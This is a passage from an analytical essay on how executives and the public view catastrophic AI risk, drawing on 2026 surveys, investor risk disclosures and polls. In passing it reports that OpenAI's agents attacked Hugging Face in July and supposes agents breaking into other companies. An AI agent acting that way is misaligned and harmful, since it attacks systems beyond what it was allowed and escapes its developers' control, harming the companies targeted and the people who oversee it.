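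Some executives do hide worries about AI, but these seem to be mostly about their jobs and their boards. Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) described surveys in which chief executives seemed more anxious than they let on. In one, by the software company Dataiku, 80% felt their jobs were at stake if AI didn't produce clear gains that year, and 57% said an AI failure could set off a crisis that damaged their brand or their customers' trust. Dataiku sells AI software to companies, so it benefits if executives feel they need help. In another survey, by Boston Consulting Group, 61% said their boards were rushing into AI.

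Some leaders of companies that use AI speak enthusiastically in public about the next five to ten years. In September, Dan Schulman, who runs the telephone company Verizon, predicted "the collapse of the 21st century" within that period. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*, he meant that a century of progress would fit into a decade. Schulman also expected AGI within 18 months, or by about March 2028. His forecast is about speed, not danger, but anyone who shares it can't dismiss catastrophic AI risk as too far off to worry about.

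Leaders of frontier developers, by contrast, describe the possible catastrophe in public while racing to build the technology, as Umoh observed. Reports differ on what they say in private. Coxon said that his colleagues were more frightened than they admitted to the press. But executives at several frontier developers privately told Axios that they were surprised by how many people dislike AI, and they regarded it as being as inevitable as the internet, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*.

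Both accounts may be accurate, because a person can think that a technology is inevitable and also that it might kill everyone. Believing it is inevitable makes the danger easier to live with, since stopping would then achieve nothing. Executives may also sound calmer with a reporter than with a colleague, even off the record.

### What companies tell investors

Companies also make public statements in their warnings to investors, where the law pushes executives to say more. In the United States, a company that sells shares to the public must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, the Supreme Court has told judges to consider both its probability and the size of the loss, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. Investors can sue if the company leaves out something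 it had to disclose.

Anthropic's draft prospectus warns of existential risk, but the warning is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. At a valuation near $2 trillion, even a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company is an expected loss of $2 billion for shareholders, which a careful lawyer would want to mention. A leader who puts the chance at 0.1% could therefore approve the same warning as one who puts it at 25%. The warning does at least show that Anthropic was willing to tell prospective investors about the possibility.

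The warning is legally useful mainly in cases short of extinction, for example if an accident makes the shares fall and investors complain that no one warned them how dangerous the technology might be.

A retailer has much less reason to put extinction in its annual report. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules, discourages companies from listing generic risks that apply to every business, as extinction does. The retailer has more reason to warn about a chatbot that leaks customers' data. Leaving extinction out of the report is no evidence that its chief executive thinks AI could never cause it.

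### What the public said

Three polls in September 2026 asked ordinary Americans about similar dangers. Politico's poll covered 2,064 adults over three days starting September 13, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on September 18, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30.

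| Pollster | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| CBS News | Their worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |

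As reported, none of the questions set a time window. Quinnipiac's wording is especially easy to agree with, because a system that "could potentially threaten" survival might have almost no chance of ending it. CBS's question covers any harm to people, so someone who expects an AI agent to steal from a few bank accounts could truthfully say yes.

The 93% at Yale's meeting isn't directly comparable with these lower figures, because the executives were asked whether Trump was wrong to call the risk a hoax. An American who told Politico that the risk was low could still think he was wrong. A national poll on Trump's claim might produce a result close to Yale's, so there is no good evidence that executives were more worried than everyone else.

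Politico's poll also makes the executives' disagreement with Trump less remarkable, because Republican executives who reject the "hoax" label are fairly close to Republican opinion in general. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction sincerely believe their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. These results are compatible, because a person can believe a warning and distrust the leaders who give it, particularly if those leaders are still building the technology they warn about.

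The public was also more willing than the executives to accept slower AI development, or at least was asked about it more often. About 86% of the public supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down, and Politico found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against. By contrast, 88% of the executives supported a conversation between Trump and Xi, which would cost their companies nothing.

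### After the summer's incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the leaders of several frontier developers called for a slower pace in September. If executives' views changed quickly after that, this should help distinguish between the explanations for why they discount the risk.

The best evidence comes from the Conference Board, because it surveys chief executives every quarter. It questioned 131 between September 21 and October 5. *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (Peck, 2026) reported that their concern about cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and that 94% named cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns. But 53% were keeping their investment plans unchanged and 36% expected to invest more, according to *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (EconoTimes, 2026).

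The incidents can't explain all of the concern, since AI had topped the same list in February, five months before the attack. A Quinnipiac poll of the public found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Although autonomous agents had caused the summer's incidents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about the agents.

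Still, the rise took only three months, which fits the accounts based on short planning horizons and losses that fall on others. An agent that can break into Hugging Face might next break into an insurer, which would pay for the damage this year. The attack made one part of a distant, shared danger immediate for the executive's own company, and her concern about that part rose. On these accounts, she had no new reason to care more about extinction, because her shares still vest on the same dates and most of the loss in a catastrophe would still fall on other people.

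Competitive pressure gave executives no reason to change their beliefs either. It would be expected to keep user companies investing, and they did keep investing, but companies have many other reasons to stick to a budget.

Explanations based on belief do predict that some people would change their minds, especially those who had trusted developers to keep their agents under control. If the summer's news also made powerful AI seem closer, it should have raised some executives' answers to a ten-year question, perhaps enough for them to stop ignoring the risk.

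Motivated reasoning is harder to test this way because it allows for both stubborn denial and sudden collapse, so neither supports it much. People who protect a comfortable belief should respond slowly to bad news, but in Bénabou's model, denial can collapse once enough colleagues give it up. The slowdown calls of September may have made it much easier for other executives to admit that they were worried.

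If executives had privately been worried all along, they would have answered frankly once someone asked them anonymously, and stayed quiet in public while Trump called the danger a hoax. This fits what happened in Washington quite well. But it doesn't easily explain 2023, when 58% of Yale's respondents said "never" even though they had no president to fear on this subject.
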